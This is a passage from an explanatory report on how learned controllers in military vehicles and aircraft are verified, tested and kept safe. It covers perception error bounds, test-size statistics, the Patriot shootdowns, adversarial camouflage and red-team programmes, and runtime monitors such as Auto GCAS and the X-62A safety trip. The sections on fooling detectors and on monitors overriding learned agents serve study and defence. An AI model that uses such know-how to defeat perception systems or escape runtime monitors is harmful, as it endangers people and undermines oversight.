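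In a more elaborate version, Hsieh and colleagues fit a simple function to the network's readings to capture its typical bias, then calculate the largest set of errors around that function that keeps the vehicle safe. A conventional program-analysis tool checks the steering code with that set in place of the network. They tried this in simulation on lane keeping and on a robot that drives between rows of corn.

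The real network was tested against the contract but not proved to satisfy it. In some conditions over 90% of the readings matched, but in parts of the state space the match was poor, partly because the requirement at each step was strict. Even at 90%, some 50 of 500 readings would fall outside the bound. Those readings may do no harm, but the proof no longer applies. The contract is still useful because it gives testers a measurable specification for perception. It also indicates where on the road, and in what light, they should collect more images.

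### Intervals and a new environment

A confusion matrix estimated from a few images can be badly wrong. If 4 of 200 readings are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. In the lane example with independent errors, the risk is about 1.5% at the low end of that interval and 70% at the high end.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) build an interval Markov decision process, in which each misreading probability can lie anywhere in its range. A model checker then finds the combination of probabilities that is worst for safety. The resulting guarantee is that, with a confidence of, say, 95% in the data, the vehicle succeeds with at least a certain probability. The US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored the work.

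Engineers then check whether the model still holds in a new environment. They collect runs there and, for each small region of the state space, calculate the probability that the new misreading rates lie within the old intervals. For an interval of 0.5% to 5%, that probability will be close to zero if 30 of 200 readings in the new environment are wrong. This calculation gives a degree of confidence in the earlier proof, whereas a frequentist test would only show that the environments differ.

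The main experiment used simulated noise instead of a camera. A vehicle had to reach a point without hitting two barriers, and the researchers took 200 readings in each of 576 regions. From the usual starting point, the guaranteed probability of success was 69%. In a comparison of environments, the guaranteed minimum was 58%. The vehicle succeeded in every run under the original conditions, so the bound held but was very cautious. Confidence in the model was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four sets of runs under the original conditions. It was zero for ten environments with a large bias in the readings, where the success rate fell to between 2.5% and 51%.

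The separation is clear, but these cases were easy to separate. Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because they could not be certain whether the model covered them, and engineers would most need help with those cases. The overall confidence is also the median across regions, so the model may fit poorly in up to half of them. Their theorem for new environments supports the more conservative choice of using the worst region's confidence. They avoided this in practice because regions with little data lower the result, but for a vehicle on a track those could well be the regions near the edge.

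A second experiment did use images of a toy car that must gain enough speed to climb a hill. The guaranteed probability of success was 99.9% from two starting states, but in both the car was already near the top and moving fast. The model had about 23,000 transitions for only two state variables, and Peper and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation.

### Acting on a set of possible positions

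While the methods above assess a vehicle before it drives, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to restrict its actions as it drives. The vehicle's perception network uses conformal prediction to output a set of states that contains the true one at a chosen rate. A shield, computed in advance, lists the actions that are safe enough in each state. The vehicle may take an action only if the shield allows it in every state in the set.

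Suppose the set contains "left of centre" and "centred". If the shield allows "straight" and "right" in the first state and "straight" in the second, the vehicle goes straight. If the set contains "far left" and "far right", there may be no action that is safe in both. In that case, the vehicle has to stop, take another image or call an operator.

Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound for a vehicle with perfect perception. If the shield allows only actions whose risk is at most λ, assuming the best possible driving over the next few steps, then the probability of failure within n steps is at most

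1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

This assumes the vehicle starts in a safe state and never gets stuck. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value tested, the bound for 30 steps is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%, which is too high to be useful. To bring it down to 5%, λ would have to be about 0.0017.

Scarbro and colleagues have no such theorem for imperfect perception. Coverage of 95% per image does not guarantee 95% coverage over a journey. If misses were independent, all 30 sets would contain the true state only 21% of the time. Even the guarantee for a single step is unproved, because the shield changes where the vehicle goes and therefore which images it takes, and these may no longer resemble the calibration images. They suggest collecting new images with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but have not yet shown that this works.

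They tested the shield on a simulated taxiing task that used a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. The task had 5,500 images and 15 possible states. The shield generally reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway. With 95% coverage, the robot seldom got stuck and completed its run more often than with an ordinary shield that relied on a single reading. With 99% or 99.5% coverage, the sets were larger, and the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs. These probabilities come from a model built on a confusion matrix, so they have the same weakness as the matrix when errors repeat.

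### Validating the perception model

All of these methods can prove something about a whole vehicle, but only with a stand-in for the camera and the network. No proof can show that the stand-in matches the real camera and network, so engineers have to show it with data. They need images from the place of use, including enough from rare and dangerous states, with the vehicle's true position measured independently. The images should come from continuous drives under the vehicle's own controller, so that repeated errors show up. Engineers must repeat much of this work when the season, camera or network changes.

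The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. Peper and colleagues collected 100 readings in each of 1,008 regions for their toy car, about 100,000 in all. Two more state variables with 30 values each would raise the total to about 90 million. Simulators can generate that many readings, but engineers then have to validate the simulator. It is probably better to find the few regions that contribute most of the risk and collect real images there, which Peper and colleagues propose as future work.

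TaxiNet estimates position and heading, which vary smoothly and which engineers can measure. A model of the supply vehicle would also need a row in its confusion matrix for soldiers lying on the track, and engineers would have to anticipate that case before they could estimate its error rates.

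## How much testing is enough when the enemy can choose the conditions?

A proof about a whole vehicle needs a stand-in for the camera, but a trial can use the real camera on a real track. Engineers run the complete system repeatedly and count the failures. For the supply vehicle, a trial might be one journey past a dummy, and the vehicle fails if it doesn't stop in time. Engineers need many trials because even a poor vehicle will often pass a few dozen in a row.

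### Trials without a failure

Suppose the vehicle fails each journey with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it completes n journeys without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that is at most α, n successes in a row would be a surprising result for a vehicle as bad as p, and engineers can say with confidence 1 − α that the true failure rate is lower. The number of journeys they need is

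n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need 299 journeys without a failure, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 is 298.1. For a failure rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same answers.

If the plan allows one failure, the 1% claim takes 473 journeys. Engineers have to decide how many failures to allow before testing starts, because extending a test after it goes badly weakens the guarantee. If they retrain the network after a failure, they must start counting again because it is a new network.

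The vehicle also has to be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it has a 22% chance of completing 299 journeys without a failure. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

The formula holds only if the journeys are independent and engineers draw them at random from the conditions of use. Driving past the same dummy 299 times in one afternoon is closer to one trial than to 299. Sampling wartime conditions at random is even harder, because nobody knows beforehand how often the vehicle will meet dust, darkness or soldiers lying on the track.

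### Where plain testing runs out

At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) applied this kind of arithmetic to flight-control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this requirement fails after about ten billion hours on average. Testers would wait 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

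They also examined a popular shortcut, extrapolating from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But the last bugs show up so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

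Few ground vehicles need to be that reliable. Supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 journeys takes 2,995 journeys, or 300 days at ten a day, which is expensive but possible. Testing becomes harder for failures that kill people, because the acceptable rate is much lower. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at its strictest safety level, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

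*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many test miles self-driving cars would need to demonstrate their safety. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars are no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years, because the developer would have to observe 96 deaths, which would require 8.8 billion miles. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Injuries and ordinary crashes are common enough that a few million miles without one would be informative.

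The amount of testing needed depends heavily on what testers compare the cars with. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, used a different criterion for fatal crashes and concluded that a few million miles would typically be enough in the United States or China. For Sweden, the figure was 1.9 billion miles, because fatal crashes are already so rare there. An armed force would first have to choose its own benchmark, perhaps the accident rate of human drivers on the same supply runs.

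### Fewer trials, more assumptions

Random trials and importance sampling estimate a failure rate. Designed experiments show which conditions matter, while falsification and adaptive stress testing search for failures without estimating how common they are. Compared with random trials, the other methods can reduce the number of trials needed, but each requires testers to know or assume something more.

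In a designed experiment, testers vary several conditions at once, in a pattern that lets them separate the effect of each. The table shows an imaginary test of the distance at which the supply vehicle first detects a person.

| Light | Ground | Posture | Detection distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Gravel | Lying | 20 m |
| Dusk | Gravel | Standing | 30 m |
| Day | Mud | Standing | 40 m |
| Dusk | Mud | Lying | 10 m |

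The average is 35 metres for people standing and 15 metres for people lying down, a drop of 20 metres. In the same four runs, dusk reduces the average by 10 metres and mud makes no difference. Testing every combination would take eight runs.

Four runs can replace the full set only if the effects add up. If dusk and mud together caused a problem, such as headlights reflecting off wet ground, testers could not tell it from an effect of posture. With more conditions, testers often aim to cover every pair of settings at least once. For ten conditions with two settings each, six well-chosen tests can do that, compared with 1,024 for every combination. They may still miss a failure that needs three settings at once, and six successes are very weak evidence about the failure rate.

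Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test than in use, then corrects for this. Each failure counts with a weight

w = (probability of the condition in use) / (probability of the condition in the test)

Suppose a soldier is lying on the track in one journey in 1,000, the vehicle hits 20% of such soldiers, and it never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is then 0.02%. Testers who run 1,000 ordinary journeys will probably see no failures. If they put a dummy on the track in half of the journeys, they will see about 100. They then weight each failure by the real frequency of the hazard divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.02%, which matches the true rate. They would need about 555,000 ordinary journeys to get an equally precise estimate.

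But the figure of one journey in 1,000 doesn't come from the test. If soldiers lie on the track in one journey in ten, the true failure rate is 2%, a hundred times the estimate. Importance sampling also relies on testers knowing roughly where the danger is. Testers who had not thought of people lying down would have had no reason to place the dummy there.

Falsification is a search for a run in which the system breaks its specification. Testers replace the pass-or-fail result with a number that measures how close the run came to failure, such as the gap between the stopped vehicle and a person in its path. At noon the vehicle might stop 5 metres short. With a low sun it stops 3.4 metres short, and with a low sun and a dirty lens, 0.2 metres. A search program keeps changing the conditions in ways that shrink the gap until the vehicle hits the person. This can be far more efficient than random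 testing. In the collision-avoidance study described earlier, Bak and Tran's directed search found near-collisions far more readily than random simulation.

A falsifier may report a failure that would almost never happen. Adaptive stress testing searches instead for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. It gives each disturbance a probability and tries to find the failure sequence with the highest sum of log probabilities. Suppose someone steps out 17 metres ahead of the supply vehicle, which will hit them if its detector misses them in seven images in a row. If random noise causes each miss independently with a probability of 1%, seven in a row have a probability of one in 10¹⁴. A cloud of dust that hides the person for a second might have a probability of one in 10,000. The search should report the dust failure, which is also the more useful one to fix.

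Even so, the probability of the most likely failure is not the failure rate, because thousands of less likely failure sequences may together be more probable. If the search finds no failures, the system may be safe or the search may have looked in the wrong places. Testers can therefore calculate a confidence level from a million random trials, but not from a million searches that find no failures.

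### Simulators and mixed tests

Most of these searches run in simulation, where a collision does no real damage. A cluster of computers might simulate 1,000 hours of driving every hour. That would make the 2,995 journeys easy to complete, but Butler and Finelli's ten billion hours would still take more than 1,100 years.

Testers can also mix real and simulated parts. In a live test, real people use real equipment. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment, and in a constructive test, software simulates both the people and the equipment. In a mixed test, the real supply vehicle could drive along an empty track while software inserts simulated soldiers into its camera images. The brakes, mud and delays would be real, but nobody would be in danger. The Department of Defense recommends both extensive simulation and mixed testing for autonomous systems.

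Every simulator result depends on how well the simulator matches reality for the purpose at hand. A simulated image that looks realistic to a person may still change a detector's output, because the detector might rely on a texture that the simulator draws too cleanly. Engineers therefore have to compare results as well as images. The most direct way is to drive real runs, reproduce each one in the simulator, and check whether the vehicle does the same thing in both. They should use runs that were not used to tune the simulator.

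A simulator used to search for failures should fail in the same runs as the real vehicle, not just equally often. Suppose the vehicle fails in 10 of 200 real runs, and the simulator fails in 10 of its 200 copies of those runs, but only two runs fail in both. The simulator gives the right failure rate, 5%, but reproduces only a fifth of the real failures. A search in this simulator would mostly find failures that the real vehicle doesn't have.

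With enough paired runs, engineers can correct a simulator that is consistently too optimistic. Suppose the real vehicle fails 35 of 500 runs, and the simulator reproduces 20 of those failures and adds no false ones. The simulated failure rate is 4%, and the correction is 3 percentage points. If a very large number of further simulated runs also gives 4%, the corrected estimate is 7%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points. The 500 real runs alone give 7% with a margin of about 2.2 points. The simulator therefore gives the precision of a little more than twice as many real runs. But the estimate still depends on real driving, so if the real runs contain no fog, the correction is worthless for fog.

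According to the National Academies' *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023), tests in controlled settings give over-optimistic results, tests in the open can endanger bystanders, and existing theory cannot reliably predict how a trained model will perform in new conditions.

### Three deaths and 41,000 flights

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows how a weapon can perform well against its intended targets and still fail badly in a war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Patriot missiles also destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The software classified targets using criteria that people had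 programmed, so the case is about operating conditions rather than machine learning.

There were some 41,000 coalition flights in the same 30 days. Let f be the probability that the system engages a friendly aircraft on a given flight, and d the probability that it engages a real missile. With N friendly flights and M missiles, the expected share of engagements that are against friendly aircraft is approximately

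fN / (fN + dM)

With two mistakes in 41,000 flights, f is about one in 20,500. By that measure, the system was right about friendly aircraft 99.995% of the time. But fN is 2 and dM is 9, so friendly aircraft made up 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%, the rate that led a US Army general to ask for an investigation. If the Iraqis had fired 900 missiles and the coalition had flown 900 flights, the same error rates would have produced about 0.04 mistaken engagements and 900 correct ones.

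The Defense Science Board made the same point about Patriot's design. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Because many batteries could detect the same aircraft, there may have been millions of chances for a mistake.

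Testers would have struggled to rule this out with ordinary tests. To show with 95% confidence that the system misidentifies fewer than one friendly flight in 20,500, they would need about 61,400 flights without an error, roughly 1.5 times as many as there were in the war. Two events also give only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. Recording how the software classifies ordinary military traffic, with no missiles loaded, would probably be the cheapest way to collect data on that many flights.

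The flight count treats each flight as a separate chance of error, but the Tornado's crew lost several protections at once. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the aircraft began its descent into Kuwait, its flight path fitted Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, though they could have been limited to those Iraq was known to have.

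The battery sent the aircraft an electronic query to check whether it was friendly and got no reply. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. A second, unencrypted set of codes could have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, which limited its crew's picture of the airspace and may also have made the codes harder to obtain. Engineers who multiplied the failure rates of these safeguards as if the failures were independent would have greatly underestimated the risk.

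The ministry says the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory study, says they had less than ten seconds. Either way, having a person in the battery was weak protection, particularly because the crew's training had stressed reacting quickly rather than recognising false alarms.

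After this accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby as a safeguard. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that this safeguard contributed to the next accident. Electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" so that they could fire if necessary. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired at once. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F-18 instead. The effect of the new standby procedure depended on the batteries' mode, so the two needed testing together.

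Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified targets. Hawley explains that the Army assumed operators would compensate for these errors, but never tested whether they could. Even when it tested new software after the war, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. More trials like these would have been of limited use without testing whether operators could compensate.

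### When the enemy picks the inputs

An enemy can look for a system's weaknesses and create the conditions that expose them, whereas nobody arranged the conditions that led to the Patriot shootdowns. Camouflage makes a target resemble its background, and decoys resemble targets. Jamming can block a sensor, satellite positioning or a radio link, disabling several safeguards at once, as the missing equipment did in Kuwait. Adversarial patterns are images designed to mislead a neural network. The certificates discussed earlier cover small changes to particular images, but a printed pattern or a net can change part of an image completely.

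This affects the arithmetic because an average error rate depends on how often each condition occurs. Consider an imaginary vehicle detector and the conditions in its test set:

| Target's position | Share of test images | Missed | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| In shade | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| Under netting | 1% | 60% | 0.60% |

The detector misses 1.95% of the targets in the test. An enemy who learns about the netting will put it over every vehicle, and the detector will then miss 60%. Importance sampling cannot correct for this because its weights depend on probabilities that the enemy controls.

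An enemy can also experiment. Suppose each new paint scheme has a 2% chance of defeating the detector. An enemy who tries 50 schemes has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of finding at least one that works, and can then paint it on every vehicle. This assumes the enemy can test against the detector or a similar one, perhaps from a captured drone. It also assumes that each scheme succeeds or fails independently, and a skilled opponent who learns from each attempt would do better.

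An enemy can use decoys to exploit the same imbalance that hurt Patriot. If there are 20 decoys for each real tank, and a weapon attacks 90% of the tanks and 10% of the decoys, the weapon attacks an average of two decoys for every 0.9 tanks. About 69% of its attacks are therefore wasted, even though it classifies 90% of objects correctly.

Testers can guard against a change in how often each condition occurs by making a claim about each condition separately. If the vehicle completes 299 trials without a failure in each of ten conditions, they can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1% in all ten. (The claim is wrong only if the rate is 1% or more in at least one condition, and the vehicle had at most a 5% chance of passing the trials in that condition.) The rate then stays below 1% however the enemy mixes the ten conditions. This takes 2,990 trials. With 2,995 trials, all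 without a failure, testers could instead show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% for one assumed mixture of conditions. For a weapon or vehicle that an enemy will study, the 1% claim is probably more useful.

It still has two gaps, because the enemy can choose within a condition, for example by finding the kind of netting that works best, and can invent an eleventh condition that wasn't tested. Random trials can't close these gaps, however many are run, so testers need people who try to make the system fail.

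### Red teams

A red team plays the part of the enemy. If it finds a disguise that defeats the detector in 40 of 100 trials, testers learn that an enemy who uses that disguise will succeed about 40% of the time, which is a rough lower bound on the worst case. If the team finds nothing, testers have no upper bound, because the team's attempts are not a random sample of what an enemy will try. A report that a system "survived red-teaming" therefore means little unless it also states what time, equipment and knowledge the team had. The attackers' failure in HACMS, DARPA's programme on secure vehicle software, was impressive partly because they had the source code.

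DARPA's programme on Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) worked on defences against deliberately misleading inputs. It supported theory, new defences and a shared software test bed called Armory, which lets researchers run the same attacks against different defences. Its researchers also published photographs of printed adversarial patterns in ordinary surroundings, since a pattern that works in a digital image may fail when photographed at an angle or in poor light. The programme also produced deliberately weak defences on which researchers could practise spotting flaws in an evaluation. They need this skill because a defence often looks strong against older attacks and then fails against someone who knows how it works.

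GARD's tools made comparisons between defences fairer, but they did not show how much danger a fielded system is in. *SABER*, DARPA's page for the later programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, says that researchers have usually tested attacks with much more control than a battlefield would allow, and that the operational security risks of military AI "remain largely unknown". Laboratory tests could overstate the danger, because dust, distance and movement may spoil an attack that works in a laboratory. They could also understate it, because a real enemy can combine a misleading pattern with jamming or a computer intrusion, which studies of a single attack leave out.

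SABER is meant to build a model red team and use it in repeated exercises. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a single 24-month phase with four stages, in which the team attacks autonomous ground and air vehicles that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. The team works in battlefield-like settings and develops new techniques as it goes. Repetition matters because a single exercise shows only whether one set of attacks worked on one version of the software.

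In answers to prospective bidders, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) says that a separate group will give the red team details of the vehicles at the start of the programme and again once that group has planned the exercises. This makes the test harder on the vehicles than an attack by an enemy who knows nothing about them. This is sensible because an enemy may capture a vehicle, but readers of the results will need to know how much the red team was told.

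DARPA's 2025 descriptions set out this design but include no success rates. Proposals were due in May 2025, so 24 months of work would run until at least mid-2027. The most useful result would be a comparison of each type of attack's success rate in the laboratory with its success rate against a moving vehicle outdoors. Testers could then judge how far to trust the much larger number of laboratory results.

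## Can a simpler monitor keep a learned controller safe in operation?

Even after long red-team testing, a vehicle may meet conditions that nobody tried. Runtime assurance addresses this with a monitor that replaces the learned controller's commands with those of a trusted fallback when the vehicle nears a safety limit. Engineers then verify the monitor and the fallback, which can both be simple, instead of the learned controller.

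*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the classic version, the Simplex architecture. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes commands. A monitor checks whether the vehicle is near a limit, and a backup controller continuously computes a safe response. Decision logic then selects which command reaches the vehicle.

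### A monitor in one line

Take a vehicle that travels at v = 10 metres per second towards a person standing on the track, and that can brake at a = 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2a) = 10 metres to stop. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, it travels another 2 metres first. If the range sensor can be wrong by up to 3 metres, a reading of 15 metres may mean a true distance of 12. The monitor therefore applies full braking when

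measured distance ≤ v²/(2a) + 0.2v + 3

At 10 metres per second, that is 10 + 2 + 3 = 15 metres. The network may fail to respond to the person at all, and the vehicle still stops in time. (If the network could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during the 0.2 seconds, the margin would have to grow by nearly a metre.)

The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. This avoids much of the problem that retraining causes for conventional methods. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller, and regard runtime assurance as an addition to it.

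The monitor has to check whether the fallback would still work, because by the time the vehicle breaks a limit it is too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. A formula is enough for this check when the fallback is braking. On an aircraft, the monitor often simulates the fallback from the current position, many times a flight, and switches to the fallback when the simulated recovery is about to fail.

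The guarantee disappears if the perception error has no limit. With a maximum error of 20 metres instead of 3, the monitor would have to act at 32 metres, which is inconvenient but possible. But if the monitor depends on the supply vehicle's person detector, a soldier lying flat produces no distance reading, so no trigger distance is large enough and the vehicle hits him even though the rule is correct. The perception error bounds discussed earlier can provide a maximum error, but only for conditions in which someone has established them.

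### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

This kind of switch brakes fully or not at all. The vehicle may also alternate rapidly between the two controllers if control returns to the network as soon as the danger passes. Engineers can prevent that by latching the switch, so that the fallback stays in control until, for example, the vehicle has stopped. Instead of switching, they can use a control barrier function, which changes the command only as much as safety requires.

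This is a safety margin h(x), calculated from the vehicle's state x, that is positive when there is room to spare and zero at the limit. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −k h

where k is a positive constant. When h is large it may fall quickly, and when it reaches zero it may not fall at all. Even if h always falls as fast as the rule permits, it shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt), which never reaches zero.

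For the braking vehicle, leaving out delay and range error, let h be the distance that would remain after a full stop:

h = d − v²/10

Here d is the distance to the person. It shrinks at speed v, while the stopping distance changes with the vehicle's acceleration u, so the rate of change of h is −v − vu/5. At 10 metres per second, with k = 1 per second, the condition becomes −10 − 2u ≥ −h, or

u ≤ (h − 10)/2

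With the person 20 metres ahead, h is 10 and the vehicle may keep its speed but not accelerate. If it is still travelling at 10 metres per second when the person is 15 metres ahead, it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more. At 10 metres, it must brake at the full 5. If the network is already braking hard enough, the filter passes its command through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest permitted command. This gives a smoother ride than the simple switch, which would have done nothing until 10 metres, but the filter intervenes earlier. A larger k delays the intervention but makes it sharper.

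The result depends on the model of the vehicle. If engineers assume the vehicle can brake at 8 metres per second squared and mud reduces this to 5, the filter lets the vehicle get too close. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, studied how such filters behave when the vehicle's motion differs from the model.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related filter on the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. It blends the pilot's command with a fallback, which is a level 180-degree turn:

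command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback

The weight λ is near 0 when the aircraft has plenty of room and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback still works. If λ is 0.75 and the pilot commands a roll of 20 degrees per second towards forbidden airspace while the fallback commands 20 the other way, the aircraft rolls away at 10 degrees per second.

On five flights in September 2024, a human pilot stood in for the unverified controller and tried to break through altitude limits and a virtual fence. Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points, but the aircraft exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g because its real response was more complicated than the model, which treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind. The filter also began to act rather far from the altitude floor. When the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the aircraft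 bobbed up and down. Giving the fallback more weight would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. In theory the filter works for any commands, but a learned agent might change its commands faster than a pilot can, which could expose other errors in the model.

### Twelve aircraft and thirteen pilots

The best-known runtime assurance system in service guards against human error. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014, is meant to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Pilots usually do so because they have passed out in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrated too long on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

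The system uses the aircraft's position and performance to predict the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery. It compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a buffer. When the path is about to touch the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

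Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives the same numbers as a minimum, also citing the company. The US Navy will also install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when equipment it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off, or select a smaller buffer for low flying.

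Researchers had to define what counts as interference. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From this, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still work. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time. The limit is tight because pilots tolerate few false alarms. One told researchers that a single unnecessary "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

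Engineers tested the system heavily before fielding it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours in one series of tests. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on whether the system avoided nuisance activations and recovered the aircraft much as a pilot would, and on training that demonstrated its reliability. Lockheed Martin's account reports saves but not nuisance activations, so it doesn't show how often the system interferes in service.

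Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a monitor on a ground vehicle. The ground doesn't move, the map already exists, and climbing is nearly always safe. Auto GCAS is seldom needed, because pilots rarely fly at the ground by mistake. Hobbs and colleagues give its reliability as 98%. If that means it works 98 times out of 100 when needed, it would prevent nearly all of these crashes. But if a monitor had to stop a learned controller from crashing once an hour, the same reliability would allow a crash every 50 hours on average.

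### Learned agents in a fighter

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme put learned agents in control of the X-62A. The first flights took place in early December 2022 (DARPA, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023), and DefenseScoop (2024) counts 21 flights by September 2023. In that time, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Engineers often made changes overnight and loaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air, according to Aerospace America.

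Changes on that scale would have meant long delays under conventional certification. The team could make them because it did not change the aircraft's protective system. According to The Air Current, that system dates from the late 1990s and monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said every flight test was rated low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said a team could update its agents using flight data and fly them again within hours.

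In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart, which is too little time for a safety pilot to provide much protection.

Programme managers said the two pilots aboard never had to take over from the AI. Even if this covers all 21 flights, it shows only that the chance of a takeover is below about 13% per flight, with 95% confidence and assuming the agents stayed the same. The number of safety trips would be more informative. DARPA and the Air Force did not disclose how often the agents won.

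The programme showed that learned agents can fly a full-size fighter close to another aircraft and that an independent protective system lets engineers change the agents quickly, but it did not show that the agents could fight. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A flew only air-to-air missions and did not use real-world sensors or face contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

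Later tests have begun to deal with the sensors. In April 2026, an agent used an infrared sensor on the X-62A to intercept a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin figures in El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. The article doesn't give the number of failed attempts. Even if there were none, 27 successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 10.5% for one kind of target.

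Uncrewed combat aircraft have no safety pilot on board. *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, 2026) describes a flight of the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force is developing to accompany crewed fighters. Collins Aerospace software flew it for four hours with a single operator on the ground. The account relies on the company and gives no information about a safety monitor, its activations or whether the software contains learned components. It is evidence that the software can command the aircraft for a whole mission, but not that a monitor can replace the safety pilot.

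### Sensors, false stops and the lack of a safe place to stop

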